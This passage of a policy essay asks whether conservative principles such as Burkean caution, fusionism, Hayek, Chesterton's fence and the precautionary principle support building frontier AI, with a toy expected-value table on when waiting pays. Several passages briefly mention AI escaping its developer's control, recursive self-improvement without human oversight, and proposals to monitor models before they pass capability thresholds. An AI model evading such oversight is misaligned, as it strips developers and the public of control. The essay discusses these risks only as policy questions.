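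Much of this dispute is about how much of AI research consists of problems with checkable answers. AI is very good at such problems and weaker at open-ended work. When Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Patel replies, in effect, that AI companies need recipes for cheaper training or smarter models rather than profound new questions, and that a machine can find such recipes by persistently trying many ideas. Events in mathematics favour his view. He notes that AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours without being able to ask powerful questions.

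Narayanan has a second argument, though, which would hold even if AI research were fully automated. The bottlenecks he cares most about are outside the laboratory. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials will still take years because of safety risks and regulation. If he is right, superintelligence in 2028 would not transform society by 2029.

### What slow diffusion would prove

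Suppose Narayanan is right about diffusion. A conservative who wants to use his argument for acceleration still has several problems.

The bottlenecks that slow AI adoption are largely things that supporters of acceleration want to remove. Kapoor and colleagues list regulation, professional norms, organisational inertia and political resistance, though they would like to loosen some of these themselves and object to bans on legal advice from AI. Someone who isn't worried about AI because institutions will absorb it at their own pace has to leave them able to set that pace. The argument therefore suits a politician who supports AI development while letting hospitals, school boards and states refuse or delay its products, but is little help to one who votes to stop states from regulating AI.

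Another problem is the level of confidence required. Erdil, the more sceptical guest in Patel's debate, still gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Someone who places the burden of proof on innovators can't treat a one-in-five chance as negligible. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their estimates matters less than the need for a plan.

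Ordinary industrial change was also hard on inherited ways of life. Dean Ball, the former Trump official whom Nicastro counts among the techno-optimists, considers the Industrial Revolution the best precedent for AI. In a reply reproduced in Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*, Ball says that the world was remade in ways nobody could have predicted, and that much of this was done to people rather than by them. He thinks it ended up for the better, but that a reasonable person at the time, perhaps including himself, would not have been crazy to oppose it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads Narayanan as expecting gradual progress over a few decades to systems that can substitute for people in much of what they do, and calls "normal" the wrong word for that. Even a gradual change of this size would trouble anyone loyal to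 a particular way of working and living.

Finally, Narayanan and his co-authors don't recommend building as fast as possible. A review in the online law journal Jotwell points out that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes or the displacement of workers. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) argues that researchers should put less effort into replacing workers and more into tools that help them. Narayanan thinks a closed loop, in which AI improves itself without human checks, is a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the computing power a company uses.

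The leading developers partly agree on that last point. In an earlier report in its *Research acceleration* series, published in September (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also warned that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Yet both companies are still automating their own research. A conservative who endorses frontier AI because it is normal therefore endorses work that could cause the one event that, by Narayanan's account, would make it no longer normal.

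### Free enterprise as an inheritance

The second argument is that AI will change a great deal, but that Americans have a tradition of such change. On this view, a Burkean in the United States defends an inheritance that includes patents, risk-taking and the freedom to start a company, not a landed aristocracy or an established church. A government that stopped people from building new machines would break with that inheritance.

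Corbin Barthold made a conservative case for building frontier AI in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, in autumn 2025. In *Tech Progress in Weimar America*, a post introducing the essay, he explained that he wrote it because he did not want the Republican Party to turn against AI, which he thought would be "an act of deep societal self-harm". In the essay, he describes American conservatism as conserving freedom, "the principles of a revolution" and the instincts of a mercantile frontier people. He traces the argument between advocates of enterprise and advocates of settled virtue from Hamilton and Jefferson to Ronald Reagan and Pat Buchanan.

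Barthold takes his theory from Frank Meyer, who gave American conservatism the doctrine of fusionism in the early 1960s. Libertarians then wanted a small state and free markets, traditionalists wanted virtue and order, and the two groups distrusted each other. Meyer argued that each needed the other's principle. Virtue compelled by the state is not really virtue, so traditionalists have a reason to protect freedom. But freedom is only the condition for a good life, and people need a tradition from which to learn what to do with it. Barthold quotes Meyer's description of the history of the West as one of "reason operating within tradition".

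Barthold thinks the tech right now fills the role libertarians once did, and the populist right that of the traditionalists. He argues that technology companies should accept that populists supply the votes, take their fears seriously, and remain open to reasonable legal guardrails. He thinks the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a bill by 99 votes to 1, went too far because it came without any plan for federal rules. He also argues that populists should remember that most conservative voters want a house, a car, holidays and children who do better than they did. He adds that AI could help conservatives directly by letting parents get lessons in classical subjects and opt out of schools whose teaching they dislike, and by helping small film-makers compete with Hollywood.

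Meyer's principle could make one person's beliefs consistent, which matters more here than whether a coalition holds. A traditionalist who believes that virtue must be freely chosen can consistently let people build and buy AI while hoping that churches and families teach them to use it well. Barthold relies more on the claim that both groups face a common enemy. He writes that opposition to communism and collectivist liberalism, not theory, held the original alliance together, and that the common enemy is now "woke progressivism". A shared enemy is a good reason to vote together, but it doesn't show that either group's beliefs are consistent with building superintelligence.

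Valuing a tradition of invention also doesn't commit a conservative to any particular invention. Americans inherited the freedom to start businesses together with courts, liability law and local self-government, and the tradition has never implied that every product should reach the market without conditions. Barthold seems to accept this, since he asks the political right to support AI development "warily but broadly". He also concedes that disruption without "cultural ballast" can corrode family, community and nation. That would justify endorsing frontier AI only while the ballast remains, and his essay doesn't explain how anyone would know when it was gone.

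### Hayek's refusal

Barthold mentions in passing that Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist whom American conservatives often claim as their own, wrote an essay called "Why I Am Not a Conservative". The essay appeared in 1960 at the end of *The Constitution of Liberty*, and both sides can use it.

Hayek called himself a liberal in the older sense, a believer in limited government and free markets. He complained that conservatives distrust new things just for being new and are too willing to use the state to slow change. A liberal, he thought, needs the courage to let change run its course even if he can't predict where it will lead. He relied on the familiar argument against central planning, that nobody knows enough to direct a whole society.

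An American conservative can borrow this more easily than a European one. Hayek observed that liberty was an old institution in the United States, so a person could defend it there by defending the country's traditions. He also praised conservative thinkers for understanding how language, law and morals had developed without a designer. Barthold's idea of an inheritance of freedom is very close to Hayek's view.

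Hayek meant the title of "Why I Am Not a Conservative" literally. He thought he differed from conservatives in his willingness to accept unpredictable change. Someone who supports AI because the future should be left open has therefore adopted a view that Hayek considered unconservative. That person may be right about AI, but would need a further argument to show that the view fits with the Burkean principle that the burden of proof falls on those who propose change.

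Hayek's reasons for trusting unplanned order also depend on many people making decisions separately, with no single mind in control. Compact uses this against today's free-market right. Classical liberals argue that if government leaves competitive enterprise alone, everyone gets richer and nobody gets too much power. Yet some leaders of the AI industry warn of a "permanent underclass". Compact adds that many people in the industry also take seriously the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that one AI project could get so far ahead of its rivals that it ended up ruling the world. Leaving AI companies alone might therefore produce the central control that classical liberals fear most.

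Ball is Compact's main example because he states the conflict openly. He regards the state as a tragic necessity, and as a classical liberal he is intrigued by the possibility that AI will one day perform enough of its core functions to make new kinds of civilisation possible. But "as a conservative, this notion makes me fearful", he writes, because he distrusts top-down projects to remake the world, including libertarian ones. Ball told Compact that he does not think Bostrom's single world ruler is a likely outcome, so the objection is weaker when applied to him than in its headline version. He says he opposes almost all AI regulation, but he has joined Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, in calling for guardrails against catastrophic risks. Holding both positions is coherent, but it is no longer an argument for unconditional acceleration.

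### Growth and its purpose

Pethokoukis's book *The Conservative Futurist* (2023) bases its case on growth. He divides people into "Up Wingers", who believe that rapid growth driven by technology can solve large problems, and "Down Wingers", who fear that any change will be for the worse. He took the terms from F. M. Esfandiary, a transhumanist who renamed himself FM-2030. Both attitudes can be self-fulfilling, since people who expect a bad future won't try to build a good one.

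According to Pethokoukis, the United States was Up Wing from the 1950s until about 1973. Since then it has had slower productivity growth and fewer great projects. Some of the causes were unavoidable, because inventors had already made the easy discoveries, but he blames Americans for others. They came to care more about avoiding possible harm than about gaining possible benefits, and they passed rules that made it difficult to build nuclear reactors, fast trains and houses. He wants more public spending on research, better infrastructure, fewer limits on building, and the fastest possible progress in AI, biotechnology, energy, robotics and space.

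The link with inherited institutions is clearest in housing. If cities allowed more building, homes would cost less, and couples could have the number of children they want or have them earlier. The argument can be extended to income, since higher wages let one parent stay at home and secure incomes give people time for a congregation or a local club. Without growth, a country may fall into disputes over who gets what. On this view, conservatives who oppose growth weaken the old institutions they admire.

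In *Accelerating to Where?*, a 2024 review in The New Atlantis, Robert Bellafiore liked many of the proposals in Pethokoukis's book but could not see what made them conservative. He argued that preventing disease and building homes are good aims for anyone, and that Pethokoukis's definition of conservatism would fit Barack Obama's voters as well as George W. Bush's. Some passages seemed to him distinctly unconservative, such as those where Pethokoukis faults the Down Wing outlook for accepting limits and praises the Industrial Revolution for leading people to stop looking backward.

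Bellafiore's alternative is a futurism that learns from the past. He compares Prometheus, who defied the gods to bring people fire, with Janus, the Roman god who looks to both the past and the future. Medieval cathedral builders took on work they would not live to see completed and relied on their descendants to continue it. If each generation starts the world again, Bellafiore asks, why would anyone begin a project that lasts longer than a lifetime? The objection is practical as well as sentimental, because new cities and settlements in space would take generations to build.

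Bellafiore's deeper complaint is that Pethokoukis, who runs a newsletter called *Faster, Please!*, leaves out politics. People disagree about artificial wombs, online pornography, extreme life extension and surveillance, and growth won't settle these disagreements because they concern what technology is for. Bellafiore argues that people can't speed up progress toward a goal without knowing what the goal is.

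The growth argument also has a gap when applied to frontier AI. Its best link between growth and family life is cheaper housing, which does not require superintelligence. And growth supports households mainly through wages. If AI does most paid work, output could rise enormously while parents lose the jobs that let them support a family without help. Askonas's example of American farms shows that more output doesn't always strengthen institutions. Pethokoukis could reply that earlier technologies created new kinds of work and that AI will too. That forecast is reasonable if AI resembles those technologies, but much less secure if the companies succeed in automating nearly everything.

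### The alliance of technology and family

Katherine Boyle, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, tried to supply the purpose Bellafiore found missing. In a talk in Washington in February 2025, which the magazine Tablet published as "The Great Tech–Family Alliance", she argued that technology must help make America "pro-family again". She said it could let parents work from home, make education cheaper and spread content online that encourages family life. AI could give every child an endlessly patient and knowledgeable tutor, giving families more control over schooling. She saw an overly powerful state as a common opponent of technologists and traditionalists.

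This is a better argument than a general appeal to growth because it is about how particular tools would help a specific institution, and anyone can check whether they do.

Within about a year, John Ehrett had declared the alliance over in The New Atlantis. He observed that the technology industry was getting what it wanted from the Trump administration, while social conservatives were losing on one issue after another. Access to abortion pills had expanded, online gambling was spreading, and a new eugenics was on the rise in Silicon Valley. The administration kept trying to stop states from placing even mild constraints on AI, and pro-family AI policy was mostly ruled out in practice.

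Ehrett thinks this was inevitable because the partners had incompatible ideas of what a human being is. He says conservatives hold what the economist Thomas Sowell called a "constrained vision". In this vision, a person has a finite body and life, is born into a particular family and raised in a particular place under particular laws, and learns from those limits what progress is for. Ehrett says AI's enthusiasts regard the same limits as obstacles, and see little reason to listen to an elder when a machine can supply all the world's information, or to spend years learning a skill that a machine can perform on request.

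Ehrett illustrates the practical side with a conversation he had with a well-known investor, who had told a meeting that AI would create a great many small businesses. When Ehrett asked him in the corridor what kind, the investor said he meant AI replacements for call centres. Ehrett writes that a single mother of three who loses her call-centre job needs work now and can't wait for a basic income that might arrive around 2040.

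Ehrett considers a rival attempt to give AI a conservative purpose. In *The Technological Republic*, Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, of the data company Palantir, argued that the industry should work closely with the state on national priorities such as defence and medical research. Ehrett finds this self-serving, but also appealing because it focuses on a particular people and its needs. He thinks "national interest" is a flexible term that has mostly let companies do what they want.

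Ehrett's evidence doesn't show that the alliance's collapse was inevitable. Social conservatives may have lost simply because they had less money and worse access, as often happens to junior partners in a coalition. Abortion pills and gambling apps don't depend on anyone's theory of AI, and one can support Boyle's tutor, or a parent's wish to work from home, without believing that people have no fixed nature. Ehrett himself regrets that the alliance ended, because he thinks innovation could have served designated goals on a human scale, such as curing cancer.

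His argument is much stronger against the larger ambition. A conservative with a constrained view of the person can easily support a tutoring program or a cancer model, but has trouble endorsing a project whose builders expect it to change "everything", including the limits that give tools like these their purpose. Boyle's case therefore supports particular uses of AI, many of which companies could build with models well short of superintelligence.

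### Caution about regulation

*Technology and the Human Person*, a June 2026 policy paper by Bret Swanson and Jay Richards, tries to cover the whole field. It was published by the Heritage Foundation, probably the best-known conservative think tank in Washington. Two of its claims seem to conflict. Swanson and Richards expect AI to be "more transformational" than computers, the internet and mobile technology combined, yet they tell policymakers to resist the urge "to act first and ask questions later".

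They support the claim about size with investment figures. The United States invested more than $2.2 trillion in the internet's networks and data centres over the three decades to 2025. They cite an estimate that investment in AI data centres and power will total $7.6 trillion over the next five years. They expect AI to amplify both the wealth and the damage that the internet brought, and they worry most about children.

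Swanson and Richards advise waiting because governments have a long record of well-meant but misguided technology policy, and because AI changes so quickly that laws will be out of date before they take effect. States are proposing hundreds of AI laws, and Swanson and Richards fear that conflicting ones would bring America's competitive edge "to a halt". Their argument against a pause is separate and rests mainly on competition with China.

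A person can consistently believe that a change is enormous and that lawmakers should be slow to respond. A surgeon may think a patient is gravely ill and still refuse to operate before seeing the scans. A bad law also does more harm when the stakes are large, as when a rule delays an important cure. Laws are often harder to undo than their sponsors expect. If Pethokoukis is right about nuclear power, Americans adopted rules in the 1970s that were still holding back reactors half a century later.

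But Swanson and Richards apply this caution only to government. Companies are also acting before they know the consequences when they spend trillions of dollars on AI. If government waits, people will have rearranged their work and schooling around AI by the time lawmakers understand it. The speed of change gives us reason to doubt that any given law will fit, but also to expect serious harm from waiting.

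Two passages in their own paper count against waiting. Swanson and Richards admit that conservatives did a poor job of anticipating and softening the harms of globalisation, and write that "we can and should do better this time". It is hard to see how anyone could do better without acting earlier. They also reverse the burden of proof for medicine, writing that after the Covid pandemic many Americans "rightly insist on more rigorous proof of reward compared to risk" for new biological drugs. They don't explain why a new drug should meet that standard when a technology they consider more transformational than the internet need not.

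They could answer that a drug enters a patient's body, sometimes under a mandate, while people can decline to use a chatbot. That difference matters for products people choose, but it doesn't apply to AI's effects on people who never chose it, such as workers whose employers replace them with it. Swanson and Richards themselves expect "wrenching changes" for many jobs and firms.

Their paper is also inconsistent about how large the change is. They suggest that AI would cause far less angst if its inventors had named it "stochastic statistical modeling", and they place wise policy somewhere between the views of those who see nothing new in AI and those who expect it to overturn civilisation. If AI is mostly statistics with a frightening name, patience is easy to defend, since Narayanan and Kapoor's slow diffusion would give lawmakers decades to learn. But Swanson and Richards can't rely on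 that argument while also describing AI as a bigger change than the last three put together, with most of the investment due within five years.

The two claims fit together best if the advice is about what kind of law to write. It would then favour narrow laws over broad ones and temporary laws over permanent ones, much as Yingling wanted the moratorium to lapse after two years. Swanson and Richards already make this sort of exception for children, favouring age-appropriate limits and more power for parents without waiting for every question to be answered. Their caution does not support having no rules for the developers of the most capable models, because that is also a policy with effects nobody can foresee.

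Asking questions first would require information that only the companies now have. When Anthropic introduced its measurements, it remarked that the world can't see what is going on inside AI laboratories. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company agree not to pass certain levels of ability until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. One of his yardsticks was a model's loss, a measure of how well it predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, partly because it ignores what models learn in later training. A law requiring companies to publish such figures would be a fairly small step, and legislators who took Heritage's advice would need them to know what to ask.

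## How much precaution does respect for inheritance require?

Burke and Oakeshott both put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a large change. That burden can be light or impossible to meet, depending on what the innovator has to prove. Neither worked out what to do about an invention that will probably do great good but might do irreparable harm. Regulators and philosophers have since studied that problem in detail, mostly in debates about chemicals, crops and genetic engineering.

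### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting before the evidence is complete. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, arranges them from weak to strong. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration goes further, covering any threat to health or the environment and placing the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. The strongest versions prohibit an activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur.

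Applied to AI, the weak version would let a legislature require safety tests even though nobody has proved that a model could cause a catastrophe. The strongest version would bar a company from training a more capable model until it had shown that the model would do no serious harm. It is hard to see how any company could show that about a general-purpose system.

Sunstein accepts the weak version. He suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify public disclosure of the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. He objects that the strong version "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries some risk and a rule against running risks therefore forbids all of them, including doing nothing. Regulators who approve drugs slowly protect patients from badly tested medicines,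 but other patients die waiting for good ones. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. When American regulators tried to ban asbestos, some of the likely substitutes were known to cause cancer. Applied to AI, the strong version would also require supporters of a pause to prove that nobody will die for lack of something AI would have discovered.

This argument has been popular on the free-market right, and the libertarian Cato Institute published a version of it in its magazine *Regulation*. But it works only if doing nothing counts as an action that needs justification. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version as a rule about who must produce the evidence, requiring firms to research the dangers of what they sell. Read this way, the rule applies to the firm with a new product and doesn't paralyse anyone else.

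A Burkean could answer Sunstein in much the same way, since existing arrangements don't need to be justified repeatedly, but that answer still requires some reason to trust them. Sunstein thinks the strong principle often looks workable because people assume that nature is benign, so they notice the risks of a new technology and overlook existing ones. Conservatives make a similar assumption about inherited institutions. Burke gave them an argument for it, but that argument doesn't cover everything that exists, such as cancer, which no tradition regards as an inheritance.

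AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues more narrowly that precautionary risk-management frameworks were designed for older "big data" systems and don't suit large language models. It prefers rules for specific applications. Such rules are reasonable for a chatbot that gives medical advice, but they do less to address dangers that arise before anyone has chosen an application, such as a model that escapes its developer's control during training.

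### Chesterton's fence

G. K. Chesterton offered a more modest rule in *The Thing*, his 1929 defence of Catholicism. A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use in it and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer tells him to "go away and think", and says that once he can explain what the fence is for, he may be allowed to destroy it (passage reproduced in Muehlenberg, 2022, *On Chesterton's Fence*). Chesterton's reason is that somebody built the fence and presumably thought it would do somebody good.

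The principle of Chesterton's fence is much less demanding than strong precaution. A reformer has to understand why an institution exists before removing it, but doesn't have to prove that life without it will be safe. A university that wanted to abolish essays because students now use chatbots would first have to explain what essays were for. If it concluded that writing teaches people to think, it might keep essays but have students write them in a supervised room.

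In *Watch out for Chesterton's fences*, a column in The Spectator, Rory Sutherland applies the passage to Silicon Valley, whose people he finds too eager to reinvent things for the sake of neatness. Frontier AI adds a further difficulty, because its developers don't choose which inherited practices it will end. A company that trains a general-purpose model doesn't plan to abolish the years that junior lawyers spend drafting dull documents. Law firms may do that later, one at a time, because the model is cheaper, and no one ever has to say what those years were for. So a school or firm adopting AI can follow Chesterton's rule fairly easily, but the rule is very hard to follow for a developer building a more capable model.

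Chesterton's fence could be a law as well as a custom, so his rule also applies to regulations. Someone who wants Congress to sweep away hundreds of state AI laws should be able to say what each was meant to do. Pethokoukis, who thinks the old nuclear power regulations cost too much, arguably passes this test because he can say what they were for.

The rule fits Burke imperfectly. Many customs are more like footpaths than fences, because nobody designed them. If Burke was right that such customs hold a wisdom nobody can put into words, a reformer could search honestly for the reason behind one, find none, and still do harm by abolishing it.

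### Cohen on keeping what exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) describes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount of value in it. People can value it as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them. He adds, more briefly, that some things must be accepted as given. His conservatism doesn't depend on things having hidden purposes.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the first kind by imagining that Michelangelo could destroy his David and reuse its rare material to carve an Eve that everyone agreed was more beautiful. On Cohen's view, he should leave David alone because it already exists and is valuable in itself, not just for its beauty. Their example of the second kind is a wedding dress, which a bride may keep even though she could easily buy a finer one.

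Cohen allowed that a large enough gain can outweigh this bias, though people should then regret what they destroyed. Pugh and colleagues think that shared history accounts for much of the bias. If Michelangelo had finished the Eve yesterday and wanted to recut her today into something even better, few people would mind much. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the bias on psychology instead. People grow attached to things that are part of their lives, even things of fairly neutral value, and it hurts to lose them.

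This gives people a reason to keep a particular parish school or local newspaper even if an AI replacement would teach or report better. It gives no reason to oppose AI that adds something, such as a new antibiotic, without destroying anything. It may even favour some uses of AI. Pugh and colleagues conclude that Cohen's view could support enhancements that preserve valuable features of human beings, and by the same logic it would support an AI system that helped the last speakers of a language record it. Quigley's version also implies that a lonely man who becomes attached to an AI companion has some reason to keep it, which few conservatives will like.

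Cohen gave his bias no fixed weight, so it doesn't settle whether a cure for most cancers would justify the end of a profession. The end of the profession would still count as a loss under that bias, even if everything the profession produced got better and cheaper.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that much of people's preference for the status quo is a mistake. They cite an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap. About 90% kept what they had, although random assignment should have left roughly half of them with the item they liked less. In another study, two groups of Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable power, 60.2% preferred their current service and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that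 the other group had. In the group with unreliable power, 58.3% preferred their current service and 5.8% chose the more reliable, more expensive service.

Bostrom and Ord propose that anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity should ask whether it would also be bad to reduce it. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side, which would be a coincidence for most quantities. If they can't, they are probably favouring the present level because it is the present level. Bostrom and Ord had in mind human intelligence, which they thought people might one day raise by genetic engineering.

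The test could also apply to the ability of the best AI models. Someone who opposes any more capable model, but would be sorry to lose the current ones, has to explain why the level reached by December 2026 is the best one. Gregory Conti doesn't have this problem because he would prefer less AI than we already have. The test is harder to pass for a conservative who has accepted every model so far and objects only to the next one. It is equally hard for a politician who resists every new AI rule and every repeal.

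Opponents of a change can pass Bostrom and Ord's reversal test by giving a good reason to keep things as they are. Bostrom and Ord mention transition costs, which may be why the United States has never gone metric, and the risk that a change will turn out badly. They think neither is enough to justify rejecting cognitive enhancement, since the transition costs come once while the benefits last, and since surprises can be good as well as bad. But they assume that the enhancement is medically safe. People disagree about whether frontier AI is safe, so the appeal to risk is much stronger there. Bostrom and Ord also concede in a footnote that the test is less decisive for very large changes. It is therefore a serious challenge to people who would freeze AI at today's level, but a very weak one to people who fear a leap to superintelligence.

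Cohen's conservative mostly escapes the test. Bostrom and Ord are concerned with errors about which outcome is better, and they grant that fondness for one's own mug may not be irrational. Someone who keeps David while admitting that Eve would be more beautiful hasn't made that kind of error. But that person can't honestly present an attachment to the old way as a prediction that the new way will fail.

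### When waiting is worth its cost

These arguments don't establish how long to wait. A simplified example with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that building a powerful AI system now brings a gain of 100 with probability 0.9 and a permanent loss of 1,000 with probability 0.1. The expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −10. Waiting brings a loss of 20 but reveals whether the system is safe, and the developer then builds it only if it is. The expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 100 − 20, or 70.

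If the possible loss falls to 100, building now is worth 90 − 10, or 80. Waiting is still worth 70, so building now is better.

| Policy | Possible loss of 1,000 | Possible loss of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | −10 | 80 |
| Wait and find out whether it is safe | 70 | 70 |
| Wait and learn nothing | −20 | 60 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 |

The third row assumes that a developer who learns nothing from a delay then makes the better choice, which is never to build if the loss is large and to build if it is small. A pause is therefore worthwhile only if somebody uses it to learn something.

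Waiting can be the best option even if what we learn is imperfect. Suppose the delay produces a test that catches half of dangerous systems and never flags a safe one. Waiting is then worth 90 − 50 − 20, or 20, which is still better than building now or never building. If the test catches only a quarter of dangerous systems, waiting is worth −5, and it would be better not to build.

Waiting is better than building now whenever the probability of disaster times the damage it would do is greater than the value lost by waiting. With a 10% risk and 20 lost by waiting, waiting is better if the damage would exceed 200. The size of the gain doesn't affect the comparison. If success were worth 1,000 instead of 100, building now would be worth 800 and waiting 880. A promise of abundance is therefore a reason to hurry only if delay uses up some of the abundance, which it might. If waiting always loses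 a fifth of the gain, as it did at first, it now loses 200, which leaves waiting worth 700 and building now still worth 800. So supporters of acceleration have a stronger argument when they talk about the people who will die before a cure arrives than when they talk about how rich everyone will eventually be.

People also disagree about whether anyone would learn anything by waiting. Supporters of a pause hope that researchers will use it to find ways to understand and monitor AI systems. Developers can reply that they learn about powerful models mainly by working with them. Both could be partly right. Even if laboratories learned little during a pause, schools, courts and employers would have time to see how existing models affect them, and a Burkean would want to know that before taking the next step. All this assumes that nobody else builds the system in the meantime, because if a rival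 does, waiting may no longer prevent the loss.

Nobody knows the probabilities, but the example doesn't need exact ones. With a possible loss of 1,000, waiting is better than building now if the chance of disaster is above 2%. When people can't judge even whether it is above 2%, some philosophers recommend choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. John Rawls thought this made sense only under special conditions, including that the other options could end in something people could hardly accept, and that people care little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees. Conti comes close to meeting both conditions, because he is content with American society as it is and doesn't want the wealth that AI's builders promise. Pethokoukis doesn't meet the second, because he wants the gains badly. Two conservatives could therefore agree about every risk and still disagree about whether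 to build.

### Conti's dilemma

The example also assumes that somebody competent decides when the wait is over. Conti, writing in Compact, doubts that conservatives can believe this. American conservatives, he argues, treat it as an axiom that government regulation goes wrong, because they expect regulators to be ineffective and biased. They can't also plan to let AI advance and rely on a future government to set up "guardrails" when the harms appear. He thinks it unlikely that anyone could slow or stop AI at the critical moment, because the technology moves so quickly and unpredictably. He calls the plan "technocratic hubris" and says the proper conservative response is "rejection, not regulatory fiddling".

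This is a good argument against a politician who disparages regulators in one speech and promises in the next to regulate AI later. But it doesn't force a distrustful conservative to reject frontier AI development, because he could, for example, trust the companies instead. In a debate about banning superintelligence that the podcaster Shapira hosted, Dean Ball said he suspected that OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors would not release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the government. His opponent, the physicist Max Tegmark, complained that AI has nothing like the Food and Drug Administration, which makes drug companies prove their case before they sell. Ball may be right about release, but withholding a model offers little protection if the danger begins inside the company.

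Another possibility is to regulate now. The American Mind's *A Conservative Approach to AGI* argues that once a machine can improve itself, the only guardrails will be the ones people have already built. Regulating now avoids the inconsistency Conti attacks, since it doesn't depend on future officials being wiser, but it still depends on present officials writing rules that will work on systems nobody has seen.

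The usual reply to Conti is that a ban needs a stronger state than regulation does. The state would have to define superintelligence before it exists, inspect data centres, punish violators and probably reach agreements with foreign governments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes conservatism as inherently sceptical of the state, with more faith in the family, private property and religion. On that view, a person who distrusts officials to run a licensing scheme should be much more alarmed by officials who can forbid a whole line of research.

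The reply is only partly right, because a stricter rule can leave officials with less discretion. An agency that licenses AI models has to judge each one, negotiate with companies that know far more than it does, and resist their lobbyists. A flat prohibition on training models above a certain size would give the agency less to decide. That may be safer if a conservative's complaint is that regulators are biased or easily captured, but it is worse if the complaint is that the state can already see and forbid too much. The prohibition would also be hard to keep simple, because developers will need less computing power to reach the same ability as methods improve, and the government would have to keep lowering the limit and watching more people.

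Conti's two proposals also need very different amounts of state power. Only a few companies can currently train frontier models, and their data centres are hard to hide, so a ban on pursuing superintelligence could begin with fairly few inspections. His limits on humanlike AI, if strictly enforced, would apply to publishers, schools and people writing letters at home. A conservative who fears an intrusive state could accept the ban and reject the limits.

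Conti replies that building AI would strengthen the state too. Governments now need citizens to pay taxes and to fight. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue and robots did most of the fighting, rulers would have much less reason to respect anyone's rights. He compares this to the "resource curse", the theory that governments with plenty of oil money can ignore their people. He also expects AI to identify anonymous speakers wherever they post. These are forecasts, and they depend on AI replacing most labour, but they mean that fear of concentrated power counts against building AI as well as against banning it. A ban would add the danger that a government forbids private companies to build the most powerful systems and goes on building them itself, so a conservative who wants a ban should insist that it bind the army and the intelligence services as well.

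### Cloning, clean air and AI

American conservatives have applied precaution unevenly. In January 2002 John Graham, an official in George W. Bush's administration, said that the US government supported precautionary approaches to risk but considered a universal precautionary principle mythical, "like a unicorn". Sunstein quotes the remark in an article largely about environmental and health rules. That same year, Bush's Council on Bioethics unanimously held that federal law should indefinitely ban cloning to produce children. The council split on cloning for medical research, with seven members in favour of allowing it and ten opposed, as M. Anthony Mills recounts in The New Atlantis' *A President’s Council on Artificial Intelligence*. The council's chairman, Leon Kass, and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama also published books in 2002 that Bostrom and Ord cite as examples of opposition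 to human enhancement.

Conservatives aren't alone in taking precautions against some risks and not others. Sunstein notes that Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef and less cautious about mad cow disease. If he is right that nobody can take strong precautions against everything, everybody has to choose which risks to guard against. It still matters whether conservatives chose on principle, because they could use that principle to decide whether AI calls for strong precautions.

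Irreversibility doesn't explain why many conservatives who wanted to ban cloning opposed strict environmental rules. Extinction is irreversible too, and the Rio Declaration was written to address that sort of damage.

The size of the sacrifice explains the difference better. A ban on cloning babies took almost nothing from anyone, whereas limits on emissions raise the price of energy and can close factories. Someone could consistently support strong precautions when they require little sacrifice and weak ones when they require a lot. But by that principle, frontier AI belongs with emissions, because stopping it would mean giving up large investments and perhaps important medicines. A conservative who relied on this principle would have to find AI's dangers much worse than those of pollution before supporting a ban.

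The council itself gave a different reason. It called cloning to produce children unethical, an objection that would remain even if more time and better tests made the procedure perfectly safe. Mills, who wants a similar council for AI, praises Kass for asking whether the ends were worthy as well as whether the means were safe. By this reasoning, conservatives opposed cloning because they thought it wrong to manufacture a human being, not because they were especially cautious about it, while they saw a polluted river as a harm to weigh against other harms.

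This principle would divide AI by what it does. A model that forecasts storms would be judged by weighing its benefits against its drawbacks. A machine that replaces a friend or parent, or a project to make human judgment obsolete, would be closer to cloning. Conti makes this comparison himself, noting that regulation and social convention severely limit human cloning although scientists have developed the ability to do it. He thinks many AI developers' hope of surpassing human nature should offend social conservatives more than anything in the dispute over transgender identity. He is also more consistent than most, since he thinks Americans are right to keep century-old environmental standards even though repealing them would raise output.

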